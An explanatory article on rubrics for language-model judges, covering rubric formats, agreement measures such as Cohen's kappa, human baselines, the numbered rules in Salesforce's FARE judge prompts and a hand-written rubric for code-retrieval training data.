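# Evaluation Rubrics for Language-Model Judges: Yes-or-No Criteria, Hand-Written Rules and Learned Rubrics

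## What a rubric does and how agreement with people is measured

A rubric is a set of written instructions that specify what to check in a piece of work and how the checks lead to a verdict or a score. Each separately checkable requirement is called a criterion. Teachers and examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays, presentations and science projects. In the past few years, AI researchers have adopted them to evaluate the output of language models. The marker is now often a language model too, called a judge, which receives a task, a response and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict. Developers use judges mostly for open-ended tasks, such as writing a legal opinion or a research report, because a program can't check the quality of such work the way it can check the answer to a sum. They use judges both to compare systems and to produce training signals for new ones.

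The word "rubric" comes from the Latin for red. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), published by ASCD, an American association of educators, the education researcher James Popham traced its use from the red headings in books that monks copied by hand to the rules for scoring student compositions, which specialists had begun to call rubrics a couple of decades earlier. Popham gave a rubric three parts: evaluative criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a strategy for turning the criteria into a score. He also observed that two raters are more likely to agree when the rules are more detailed and constraining, though he advised teachers to give up some agreement where it got in the way of instruction. Some education researchers still reserve the word for instruments that describe levels of quality and call a list of yes-or-no questions a checklist, but work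 on language models mostly ignores that distinction.

### One requirement in three formats

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether she can return a lamp. The shop takes returns within 30 days, with a receipt. The chatbot replies, "Of course! Bring the lamp and your receipt to any branch and we will refund you." The reply is friendly and clear, but it leaves out the deadline.

With a holistic rubric, the judge makes one overall judgment, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how well the reply informs the customer about returns. This reply might get a 3. With an analytic rubric, the judge rates each criterion separately, and the same judge might give the reply 2 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 5 for tone. With a yes-or-no check, the judge answers a question about the requirement, such as whether the reply states that returns close after 30 days, and the correct answer here is no.

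A curt, muddled reply that gave both conditions could also get a holistic 3. The analytic scores show that the problem is completeness, but two judges could still differ over whether missing one of two conditions deserves a 2 or a 3. The yes-or-no question leaves much less room for disagreement. Its drawback is that a reply with a vague hint ("returns are time-limited") gets the same "no" as a reply with no hint at all. Rubrics made of such questions are analytic rubrics with the smallest possible scale. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call them atomic because the evaluator answers "whether" and not "how much".

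Several criteria still have to yield one result. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), another survey, writes the usual method as a weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of weights

Suppose the shop checks three things: the deadline with weight 3, the receipt with weight 1 and politeness with weight 1. The reply about the lamp scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4. With equal weights it would score 0.67, so the weights, like the wording, are part of the standard. A developer can also give the judge the whole list and ask for a single score, which costs less but hides how much each criterion contributed. *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based judging (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), instead puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next. Other rubrics are numbered rules without weights,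 like those in the prompts of the FARE judge.

### Where the standard comes from

A person can write the rubric by hand, which draws on their expertise but takes a lot of time. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, reports that each item in one Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time.

A model can also write the rubric, and in the strict sense a generated rubric is one it writes from the task alone, without seeing human verdicts. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline close to this. It samples several rubrics from a language model, keeps the one that best separates good responses from bad, adds criteria for overlooked requirements and removes shallow or misdirected ones. The pipeline uses example responses and counts how many pass each criterion, but no person has graded those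 responses. Across five benchmarks, scores from its rubrics aligned 9% better with scores from expert-written rubrics than scores from the best rival generator did. The comparison did not measure agreement with people's own verdicts on the responses.

To learn a rubric, someone collects human scores, preferences or comments, and a procedure adjusts the rubric's text, or the model that writes it, to fit them. For example, given a few hundred chatbot replies marked by a manager, the procedure might find that the manager fails every reply that omits the deadline, and add a rule that replies must state it.

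The same marks could be used to train a judge. Training adjusts the judge's weights, the numbers inside the model, until its verdicts match the manager's. The judge may then fail replies that omit the deadline, even though there is no written rule about deadlines. *The Rules of the Game* draws this contrast between rubrics and reward models, which are trained to output a single score and whose notion of quality is implicit in their parameters.

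A learned rubric is text that a person can read, dispute, edit and give to another judge, whereas a trained judge's standard stays with that judge. People often confuse learned rubrics with trained judges because both start from the same human labels, both are called "learned", and developers test both by agreement with people. A learned rubric may even come from a trained generator. If researchers train a judge and rewrite its rubric in the same experiment, they cannot tell from a rise in agreement which change helped. They could find out by giving the new rubric to an untrained judge.

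### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of items on which its verdict matches the human label. It flatters a judge whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each gave verdicts at random but kept their own overall proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative below that.

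Take 100 chatbot replies, nearly all of which do state the deadline. A person and a judge check each one.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Person: no | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 replies. Each answers yes 95% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the replies and both say no on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, for a total of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The judge found only one of the five faulty replies. A judge that always answered yes would reach a higher agreement, 95%, but its kappa would be exactly 0. If half the replies had been faulty and both raters had answered yes half the time, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

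Published studies contain cases like this. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether the intended feature had changed in each of 100 altered texts. One answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98, so they had 98% agreement but a kappa of 0.00. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports 78.6% exact agreement but a kappa of −0.11 on one of its quality scales.

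Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because one label dominates its validation sets. It instead reports raw agreement alongside PABAK and Gwet's AC1, two substitutes that estimate chance agreement differently. For the table above, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is about 0.91. A reader could not guess from either figure that the judge missed four of the five faulty replies. But kappa also has a weakness here, because it depends on very few cases. If the judge had caught three of the five faulty replies, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.58 instead of 0.16. When one verdict is rare, the safest course is to print the whole table and collect more examples of that verdict before drawing conclusions.

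Many papers describe kappa values using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for the cut-offs. The same judge can fall into different bands on two datasets merely because the verdicts are more unevenly split in one.

### Measures for scores, classes and rankings

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) applies the same correction to ordered scores and weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. QWK can be high even when exact agreement is modest. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the human score exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and came within one level on 98.5%, and its QWK was 0.84.

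Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "no" verdicts, precision is the share of the judge's "no" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true "no" cases that the judge finds. In the chatbot table, F1 is 0.96 for "yes" and 0.20 for "no", which gives a macro F1 of 0.58.

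Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, measures whether the judge and the human raters put responses in the same order, regardless of the size of the scores. As Nagl points out, the correlation can be perfect even if every grade is three points too high. This does not change the ranking, but it affects who passes. Linear correlation also fails to detect such a shift. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models as judges of answer accuracy. Linear correlation with the average human score was at least 0.80 for 36 models, but only 27 of them also passed a test based on kappa. The other nine gave scores that rose and fell with the human scores but did not match them closely enough.

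Preference accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the judge picks the response that a human labelled as better. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, so guessing yields about 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preferences, the best judge by kappa agreed with people on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues believe they raise it and attribute gaps of this size to that effect. With two evenly used verdicts, 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa figure apparently keeps them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same judge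 had 95.6% accuracy and a kappa of 0.90, close to what the formula predicts.

### Human raters as the comparison point

An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless we know how well people agree with each other on the same task. A judge with a kappa of 0.6 does about as well as another person would if two careful raters also reach 0.6, but it is poor if they reach 0.9. People can disagree a great deal. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 examiners graded each script with a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another German mock exam, the spread was 5.25 points among examiners without a grading scheme and 2.94 among those with one. So low agreement between people may be a fault of the rubric, and a better rubric can reduce the disagreement.

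When a judge's agreement with people is compared with people's agreement with each other, both figures have to compare one rater with one other rater. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, does this. Six annotators each gave yes-or-no labels to 30 responses, and the judge labelled the same ones. Kappa was 0.71 pooled over all the judge-person comparisons and 0.76 over pairs of people. Han and colleagues did the same with 1,994 answers, each scored by three people. They averaged the judge's kappa with each person and compared that average with the human-human figure of 0.801. Their highest-scoring judge reached 0.813.

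Many studies instead compare the judge with an average or a majority of people, while comparing the people only with each other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at 0.158. This gap overstates the judge's advantage, because averaging 16 people cancels most of their individual quirks and leaves a much steadier target. Averaging also had a large effect in a 1968 study that Nagl cites, in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. A fair test would also compare each expert with the average of the other experts.

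An average or a majority label can also hide a legitimate disagreement. Nagl reports that three examiners grading Thai bar-exam essays read an unclear grading rule in different ways. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. If agreement were measured against the majority label, this would count as success.

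### Why judges can agree with each other and not with people

Judges from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share the same biases, such as favoring long or confident answers. Three judges could all accept "returns are time-limited" as a statement of the deadline, agreeing perfectly with each other but not with the manager, who wanted the number 30.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, measured both kinds of agreement. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments for 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students and three judge models rated each step of the reasoning. The judges agreed with each other more than the students did on comprehensiveness, scored from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that handles several raters and ordered scores, was 0.41 for the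 judges and only 0.09 for the students. Yet each judge's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.33.

The low human alpha exaggerates the contrast. The students gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This narrow range of scores lowers alpha, and it also lowers the correlations between judges and students. The study is small, too. It is decent evidence that agreement among judges cannot replace a check against people, but weak evidence about how far these judges are from good legal graders. The judges matched the students 96 to 98% of the time on whether a step was present at all, but this also proves little because nearly every step was present.

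For some benchmarks, the only evidence that the judging is reliable is that the judge models agree with each other. *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses questions from Brazilian examinations for judgeships. Its four judge models ranked the systems almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. That may well be true, but a shared bias would also produce high agreement, and Nagl's review lists no comparison with human graders for this benchmark. Rankings of whole systems also average over many answers, which hides disagreement about single ones. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges check research reports against expert criteria, both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but they agreed on individual criteria 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

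A judge's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence, because a judge that always chose the first response would agree with itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95, but favoured responses for their position in the prompt. The order of each pair was swapped so that neither position had an advantage, yet the share of wins for one position still differed from one half by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 12.5 for Gemini.

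## Numbered rules in the prompts of the FARE judge

FARE, short for Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators, is a pair of judges that Salesforce AI Research released in October 2025. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025) trained the judges, which have 8 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 2.5 million examples of judging, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and other reasoning. The examples cover five tasks: picking the better of two responses, finding the faulty step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference answer, checking an answer without one, and scoring a response from 1 to 5. The team published its prompts for the first three tasks, and each prompt contains a short numbered list of rules.

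### What goes in and what comes out

A FARE judge turns an input x = (p, q, R) into an output y = (c, j). The protocol p contains the task description and the rubric, q is the original question, R is the set of responses to judge, c is a written critique, and j is the verdict. For the shop's chatbot, q would be the customer's question about the lamp, R would contain the single reply, and p would contain the shop's rules about deadlines and receipts, along with an instruction to answer yes or no. In a pairwise task, R contains two responses and j is A or B. A developer who needs speed can prompt for j alone.

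About 1.4 million of the examples come from existing datasets, with labels from people or strong language models. The Salesforce team wrote a rubric by hand for each of these datasets, including a three-rule rubric for code retrieval. The team followed the original annotators' instructions where these existed, and otherwise based the rubric on the dataset's contents and subject. Rubrics written without instructions are guesses at the standard behind the existing labels, and the team reports no check that a person applying them would assign the same labels.

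The other examples are synthetic. For some, the team inserted errors into correct tool calls (commands a model sends to other software). For the rest, 12 models answered questions with known answers, and the team marked each response correct or incorrect.

### The rules one by one

The rules in the three prompts have six functions. They state what to judge, set the property that decides the verdict, provide a fallback, exclude certain evidence, warn against a bias, or specify the form of the explanation.

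| Prompt | Rule, in paraphrase | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 1. Look for mistakes in the content and choose the response that is sound and free of error | Object of judgment; deciding property |
| Pairwise | 2. If both responses contain errors, choose the one that reaches the correct result | Fallback |
| Pairwise | 3. Avoid biases such as order, length and formatting | Bias warning |
| Step-level | 1. The solution may be incomplete; assess each step | Object of judgment; excluded evidence |
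| Step-level | 2. Look for mistakes and decide whether each step is logically valid | Deciding property |
| Step-level | 3. Explain the assessment of each step and the cause of any error | Form of explanation |
| Step-level | 4. Avoid biases such as length and formatting | Bias warning |
| Reference-based | 1. Decide whether the answer is consistent with the reference answer | Object of judgment; deciding property |
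| Reference-based | 2. Treat the reference as correct and the question as valid | Excluded evidence |
| Reference-based | 3. Compare final answers only and ignore errors in the reasoning | Excluded evidence |
| Reference-based | 4. Accept a different expression that has the same meaning | Deciding property, widened |
| Reference-based | 5. Ignore the reasoning; if there are several blanks or options to select, all must be correct and match exactly | Excluded evidence; deciding property, narrowed |

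The same solution can pass under one of these prompts and fail under another. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. With the step-level prompt, the judge should return the number of the step where the student crossed out the sixes. With the reference-based prompt, it should accept the answer, because only the final result counts. With the pairwise prompt, it should prefer a solution that divides top and bottom by 16 to the student's. But it should prefer the student's solution to one that divides correctly and then miscopies the result as 1/3, because both contain an error and only the student's reaches the correct result.

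The pairwise rules do not cover pairs in which both responses are free of error, or in which both reach different wrong results, but the judge must still answer A or B. This matters little in the many reasoning benchmarks where one response in each pair is right and the other wrong, but it would matter a great deal for the shop, where two replies can both be accurate and differ only in helpfulness.

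In the reference-based prompt, the judge must explain why the response is "correct, incorrect, or invalid", but it can return only two verdicts, and no rule covers an invalid response.

There is reason to doubt that warnings against bias reduce it much. The pairwise prompt contains such a warning, but when the team swapped the two responses, the smaller FARE judge still changed its choice on about 18% of pairs and the larger one on about 17%. The models they were trained from changed their choice on about 27% and 22% of pairs, respectively. If those models saw the same prompt, the improvement came from training, not the warning.

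Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the descriptions of the scores 1 to 5 in a rubric and measured how much judges favoured a score for its place in the list. Telling the judges to ignore the order reduced this bias by only about 1%, while adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. The experiment concerned the order of scores, not of responses, but it suggests that examples reduce order bias more than warnings do.

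### What the numbers do

The numbers separate the rules and make them easy to refer to, but none of the three prompts includes a general rule for resolving conflicts between them. In a list of ordered rules, later rules qualify, limit or back up earlier ones. The pairwise fallback does back up the rule before it, but only through its opening condition, "if both responses contain inaccurate information", so it would work just as well at the top of the list.

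Two rules in the reference-based prompt can conflict. Suppose a question has blanks for a train's arrival time and the length of the journey. The reference answer is "14:30" and "90 minutes", and the candidate wrote "2:30 pm" and "an hour and a half". The answer is correct under the rule about different expressions, because the meaning is the same, but incorrect on a literal reading of the rule about several blanks, which requires each entry to "match the standard answer exactly". Salesforce probably meant only that no blank may be wrong, but the prompt does not make this clear.

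The numbering does not settle the conflict either, because a judge that gives priority to earlier rules would accept the answer, while a judge that treats later rules as exceptions would reject it. An explicit precedence clause would remove the doubt and let the answer pass: "If these rules conflict, the rule on equivalent expressions prevails, and 'exactly' means that every blank must be right." A teacher marking a spelling test would want the opposite clause, because the test measures exact form.

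*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a judge obeys a rule for conflicting criteria. It uses pairs of responses to simple tasks, such as arithmetic sequences and unit conversions, with five yes-or-no criteria that include correctness, completeness and concision. In 1,345 pairs, each response was better than the other on at least one criterion. The prompt told the judge to name no winner in such cases, and forbade it to infer weights or priorities or to count which response won more criteria. A judge that names a winner there has either broken the rule or misread the responses. To tell which, another version of the prompt replaces the responses with a correct list of which one did better on each criterion. A developer could test a precedence clause in the same way, using answers on which two rules conflict.

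Some developers deliberately let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. *PReMISE* (2026) also numbers the criteria in its pairwise prompt, but instructs the judge to use its own judgment in weighing the ones that matter for each pair, so the numbers clearly don't indicate priority.

The list form may matter less than how the rules combine. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same requirements as a yes-or-no checklist, as a single paragraph, or as items to score from 1 to 5. On security reports with planted flaws, judges using six hand-written requirements passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports and caught every flaw in all three forms. The form made a large difference on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. With ten requirements, judges passed 41% of the faithful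 responses when using the checklist and 75% when using the paragraph.

The researchers attribute the gap to how the checklist results were combined. A response failed the checklist if it missed any one item, whereas a judge given the paragraph could overlook a borderline fault. FARE's numbered lists are closer to the paragraph in this respect, because the judge reads all the rules and returns one verdict. The comparison did not isolate the effect of numbering the rules, but it suggests that a developer should first consider whether breaking any one rule fails the response.

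### Experiments on order

In principle, moving a rule should not change a verdict unless the rubric gives its position a meaning. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues ran the closest test of this, although their criteria were independent of each other, unlike some of FARE's rules. Six open-weight judges scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. Each prompt listed all the criteria for the text, and the judge gave a score from 1 to 5 on each, without an explanation. The researchers rotated the list forwards and backwards so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position.

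In 58 of the 60 combinations of six judges and ten criteria, the criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score. The gap in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, on a scale that spans four points.

The effect on agreement with people was smaller. The researchers compared the average score over rotated orders with the average of the same number of readings in a fixed order. Rotation raised the correlation with human scores for every judge on both datasets, by 0.006 to 0.090, and six of the twelve gains were statistically significant. Random orders did about as well as rotation. The gain seems to come from averaging over different orders, so the experiment does not identify a best order. It also does not show whether a judge that explains itself before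 scoring, as FARE normally does, would be as sensitive to order.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the score descriptions in the prompt, listing them from 5 down to 1 or at random instead of from 1 up to 5. Between 19% and 46% of scores changed, depending on the judge, the dataset and the new order. Correlation with human scores rose slightly in some cases and fell in others, so ascending order had no consistent advantage.

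Small changes in scores can still change which response ranks first. When Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues averaged scores over ten orders of the score descriptions instead of using one fixed order, the top-ranked response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. This would affect a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of several responses, even if the correlation with human scores barely changed.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) tested the effect of rearranging whole sections of a prompt. The order had a negligible effect when the model scored without a rubric. When the model used a rubric, 8 of 14 comparisons showed an effect above the study's threshold, and the effects were larger when the rubric came last. The study describes the effect as small and recommends keeping the order fixed across runs.

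*Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) also provides indirect evidence, from writing tasks. It gave models tasks with seven requirements each and varied the order of the requirements. Most models satisfied more requirements when the hardest came first. Llama 3 8B satisfied 53% when they ran from easy to hard and 61% when they ran from hard to easy. A numbered rubric is also an instruction with several requirements, so a judge might apply the rules in some positions less reliably, but this experiment did not test that.

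Judging each criterion in a separate call, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, prevents the order of the criteria from affecting the result. FARE's pairwise rules would be awkward to split this way because the fallback applies only after the judge has found errors in both responses. None of these experiments reordered such conditional rules, so it is unknown how much the order matters for FARE.

### What the training rewards

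Salesforce trained FARE by rejection sampling, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. The procedure has four steps, which the team repeated on one batch of examples after another:

1. The current model judges each example four times, usually writing a critique and then a verdict.
2. The team compares each verdict with the label.
3. For each example, one randomly chosen attempt with the correct verdict stays in the training set. If all four verdicts are wrong, the example drops out.
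4. The model trains on the attempts that remain, and the updated model judges the next batch.

The filter checks only the verdict, so a critique that misapplies a rule or ignores the rubric can stay in the training set if its verdict matches the label. On a two-way choice, a model that guessed at random four times would match the label at least once on about 94% of examples (1 − (1/2)⁴). Real attempts are much better than guesses, and a model that follows a good rubric should be right more often than one that doesn't. But the training rewards following the rules only to the extent that doing so leads to the labelled verdict.

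The team also deleted the critiques from 40% of the smaller judge's training data and 60% of the larger judge's, so that the model learned to give a verdict directly. FARE therefore judges partly by the hand-written rubric it receives and partly by a standard it learned in training.

### Why the benchmark scores do not isolate the rules

FARE did well on several benchmarks. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find errors in mathematical solutions, the larger FARE judge scored 84.4. GPT-5 scored 84.6 with the same prompt, and gpt-oss-20B, the model that FARE judge was trained from, scored 73.9. These scores don't measure how much the rules contribute, because all three models were given the same rules. Comparisons with other trained judges don't measure it either, because those judges had different prompts, training data and starting models.

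Results on When2Call suggest that the judge may have learned part of its standard without a written rule. This benchmark tests whether a model chooses correctly between using a tool, answering directly, asking a follow-up question and declining. The published pairwise rules don't cover when a tool is appropriate, yet training raised the smaller judge's score from 59.7 to 80.3, above GPT-5's 75.8. The improvement most likely came from preference pairs in the training data that were produced by the same project as the benchmark.

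Xu, Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system to see what it contributes. They varied the share of training examples without critiques, compared an easy-to-hard order of examples with a random one, and tested whether to keep the larger model's intermediate reasoning in the examples without critiques. They also compared judging with and without a critique. The prompts for these two modes contain identical pairwise rules, but dropping the critique raised the smaller judge's average on the pairwise benchmarks from 66.0 to 69.2. For the larger judge, dropping both the critique and the intermediate reasoning lowered the ProcessBench score from 84.4 to 73.3. The team reports no ablation that removed, reworded or reordered the rules.

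Testing both the starting model and the trained judge on the same examples, with and without the rules, could show whether the rules help and whether training makes the judge more or less dependent on them. High accuracy alone isn't enough to establish either. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on compliance decisions in 20 domains. Many correct verdicts stayed the same after the researchers deleted the relevant rule, replaced it with another or reversed its meaning. The verdicts depended much more on the rule in cases where it determined the outcome. Most of FARE's benchmarks contain problems whose correct answers do not depend on a rubric, so a judge that can solve a problem could often reach the right verdict without any rules in its prompt.

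## A three-rule rubric for code retrieval

The Salesforce team published one of the rubrics it wrote by hand for FARE's training data. The rubric is for issue localisation, the task of finding the parts of a program that developers must edit to resolve an issue. An issue is a report of a problem, which might be a crash, a wrong result or a missing feature. A program can contain thousands of functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), and a fix may involve only one or two of them. The judge receives the issue and a single function, and decides whether that function needs editing.

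AI agents can look for the functions that need editing by opening files and following clues, but this is slow and can cost more than 60 cents per issue. In *SWERank*, Gangi Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank a program's functions by how likely they are to need editing. Ranking costs one or two cents per issue. The FARE team later reused the SWERank training dataset, SweLoc.

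### From pull requests to verdicts

SweLoc is built from pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit to a project for approval. Gangi Reddy and colleagues started with the repositories of 11,000 leading Python packages. They removed near-duplicates, projects with less than 80% Python code and projects that appear in their test benchmarks, which left 3,387 repositories. From these they collected 67,341 pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, a sign that the developers had checked the fix.

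Each pull request provides the text of the issue and a copy of the code before the fix. Each function the developers modified becomes the positive example in its own training instance, so a fix that changes four functions yields four instances. The negative examples are functions in the same project that the developers did not modify.

Issues are often vague and may have little visible connection to the code that changed, so the team filtered the instances. It ranked each project's functions by similarity to the issue using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The team kept an instance only if its modified function ranked in the top 20. For negatives, it took up to 15 of the unmodified functions most similar to the issue. Researchers call these hard negatives because a model can't rule them out just for being off topic.

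When the team skipped the filter, training made its smaller retrieval model worse. But the filter also discards cases in which the function to edit has little in common with the complaint, and those are often the cases that require the most understanding of the program.

A ranking model only has to put the positive above the negatives, but a judge has to give a verdict on each function. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce therefore turned each pairing of an issue with a function into a separate yes-or-no task, with the issue in place of the question and the function in place of the response. They labeled positives "Correct" and negatives "Incorrect".

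### What each rule prevents

The rubric has three rules, given here in paraphrase:

1. Decide whether the function is a relevant candidate for editing, given the issue.
2. A function is relevant if developers need to modify it to address the issue.
3. Modifying the function need not resolve the whole issue, but it should make progress towards resolving it.

The first rule describes the kind of question the judge has to answer. In most of FARE's training data, a correct response is one without mistakes. In code retrieval, the correct response is often a function with a bug. A judge that penalised mistakes, as FARE's pairwise rules require, would reject these correct responses.

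The rule on relevance excludes functions that only share a subject with the problem, as well as many functions where the problem appears but did not start. *SWERank+* (Gangi Reddy, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering ten programming languages, describes a case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint crashed in a function that validates search patterns, and the error message pointed there. The bug was in another function, which split a comma-separated list of patterns before validation. A judge with a loose idea of relevance would accept the validator, but the rubric excludes it because editing it would be the wrong fix.

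The rule on partial fixes is needed because SweLoc labels each modified function separately. If a fix changes two functions and neither change resolves the issue alone, a strict judge could mark both functions incorrect, although both are labeled "Correct". In the terms used for FARE's other prompts, the partial-fix rule is a later rule that qualifies an earlier one.

Fixes that change more than one function are common. The dataset for SWERank+ has 155,663 instances from 56,279 pull requests, or about 2.8 modified functions per pull request. The average ranges from 2.1 in Python to 3.9 in C, even after a similarity filter removed some functions. It's easy to find one of the functions and miss the others. On SWE-Bench-Lite, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects, an agent called LocAgent had every modified function among its top ten suggestions for 82.0% of the simplest issues, but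 for only 47.1% of issues whose fix changed two or three functions. Some of that drop is expected, because success requires finding every modified function.

The same rule also requires the edit to make progress. Without that condition, a judge could accept any function where a harmless change is possible. The rubric doesn't define progress, though, so judges might disagree about whether adding a log message to help developers find the bug later counts as progress.

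### One issue and four functions

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples also has a website, and a customer files this issue: "I bought a lamp at 9 a.m. on 1 March. On the afternoon of 31 March, the return button was gone from my order page. I used the link in my email instead and got a message that the return period was over. You promise 30 days."

The website calculates the deadline to the minute, so the return period ended at 9 a.m. on 31 March. The developers fix this by changing two functions to compare dates and ignore the time of day.

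| Function | What it does | Did the developers edit it? | Verdict under the rubric | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `accept_return` | Compares the current time with the deadline and accepts or rejects a return | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| `show_return_button` | Makes the same comparison to decide whether the button appears | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| `check_warranty` | Checks whether a repair request is within the two-year warranty | No | Incorrect | Incorrect |
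| `return_deadline` | Calculates the deadline as the time of purchase plus 30 days | No | Arguably correct | Incorrect |

Editing `show_return_button` alone would bring the button back, but pressing it would lead to the same rejection. Editing `accept_return` alone would make the email link work but leave the button hidden. The judge could not accept either one without the rule on partial fixes.

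`check_warranty` is a typical hard negative. Its text resembles the issue because it also deals with purchases, dates and time limits, but changing it would not help the customer.

`return_deadline` is the difficult case. Both edited functions call it to get the deadline. If it returned the end of 31 March instead of 9 a.m., both comparisons would work unchanged, and one edit would resolve the whole issue. A judge that follows the rubric could reasonably accept this function, which is labelled "Incorrect" only because the developers chose the other fix.

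The word "need" in the relevance rule makes this worse. There are two possible fixes, and each function could stay the same if developers chose the other one, so they don't strictly need to modify any of these functions. On that reading, the judge should reject all four, including the two labeled "Correct". If "need" instead means that the function belongs to some reasonable fix, `return_deadline` also qualifies. A judge could match all four labels only by guessing which fix the developers chose.

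Functions like `return_deadline` are probably overrepresented among the negatives. The SweLoc team made the negatives challenging by choosing the unmodified functions most similar to the issue. A function where the fix could have gone will often be among them, and it is then wrongly labeled as a negative.

Such errors do more harm when the data is turned into verdicts. In tests of the SWERank models, a result counts as a success if all the modified functions are among the top five or ten suggestions, so `return_deadline` can appear there too without penalty. With a yes-or-no label, a judge that accepts it is marked wrong. FARE's training, which filters attempts by verdict alone, would discard a careful argument for accepting `return_deadline` and could keep a poor argument for rejecting it. The judge may then learn to predict which fix developers tend to prefer, which is a useful skill but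 not the one the rubric describes.

### What a code change records

The SweLoc labels record what developers changed. No annotator judged whether each function was relevant to the issue. A developer who edits `accept_return` shows that this was one way to fix the problem, but gives no opinion on `return_deadline` and may never have looked at it. A judge that matches these labels has predicted developers' edits, which is weaker evidence that it can judge relevance than agreement with people who assessed relevance directly.

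Labels of this kind take almost no work to collect, and they give every system the same target. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents on bugs that require changes in several places, uses developers' fixes as its standard for that reason. It also acknowledges that equivalent fixes may modify different files, which undercuts its claim that an agent cannot produce a correct fix if it misses any file the developers changed.

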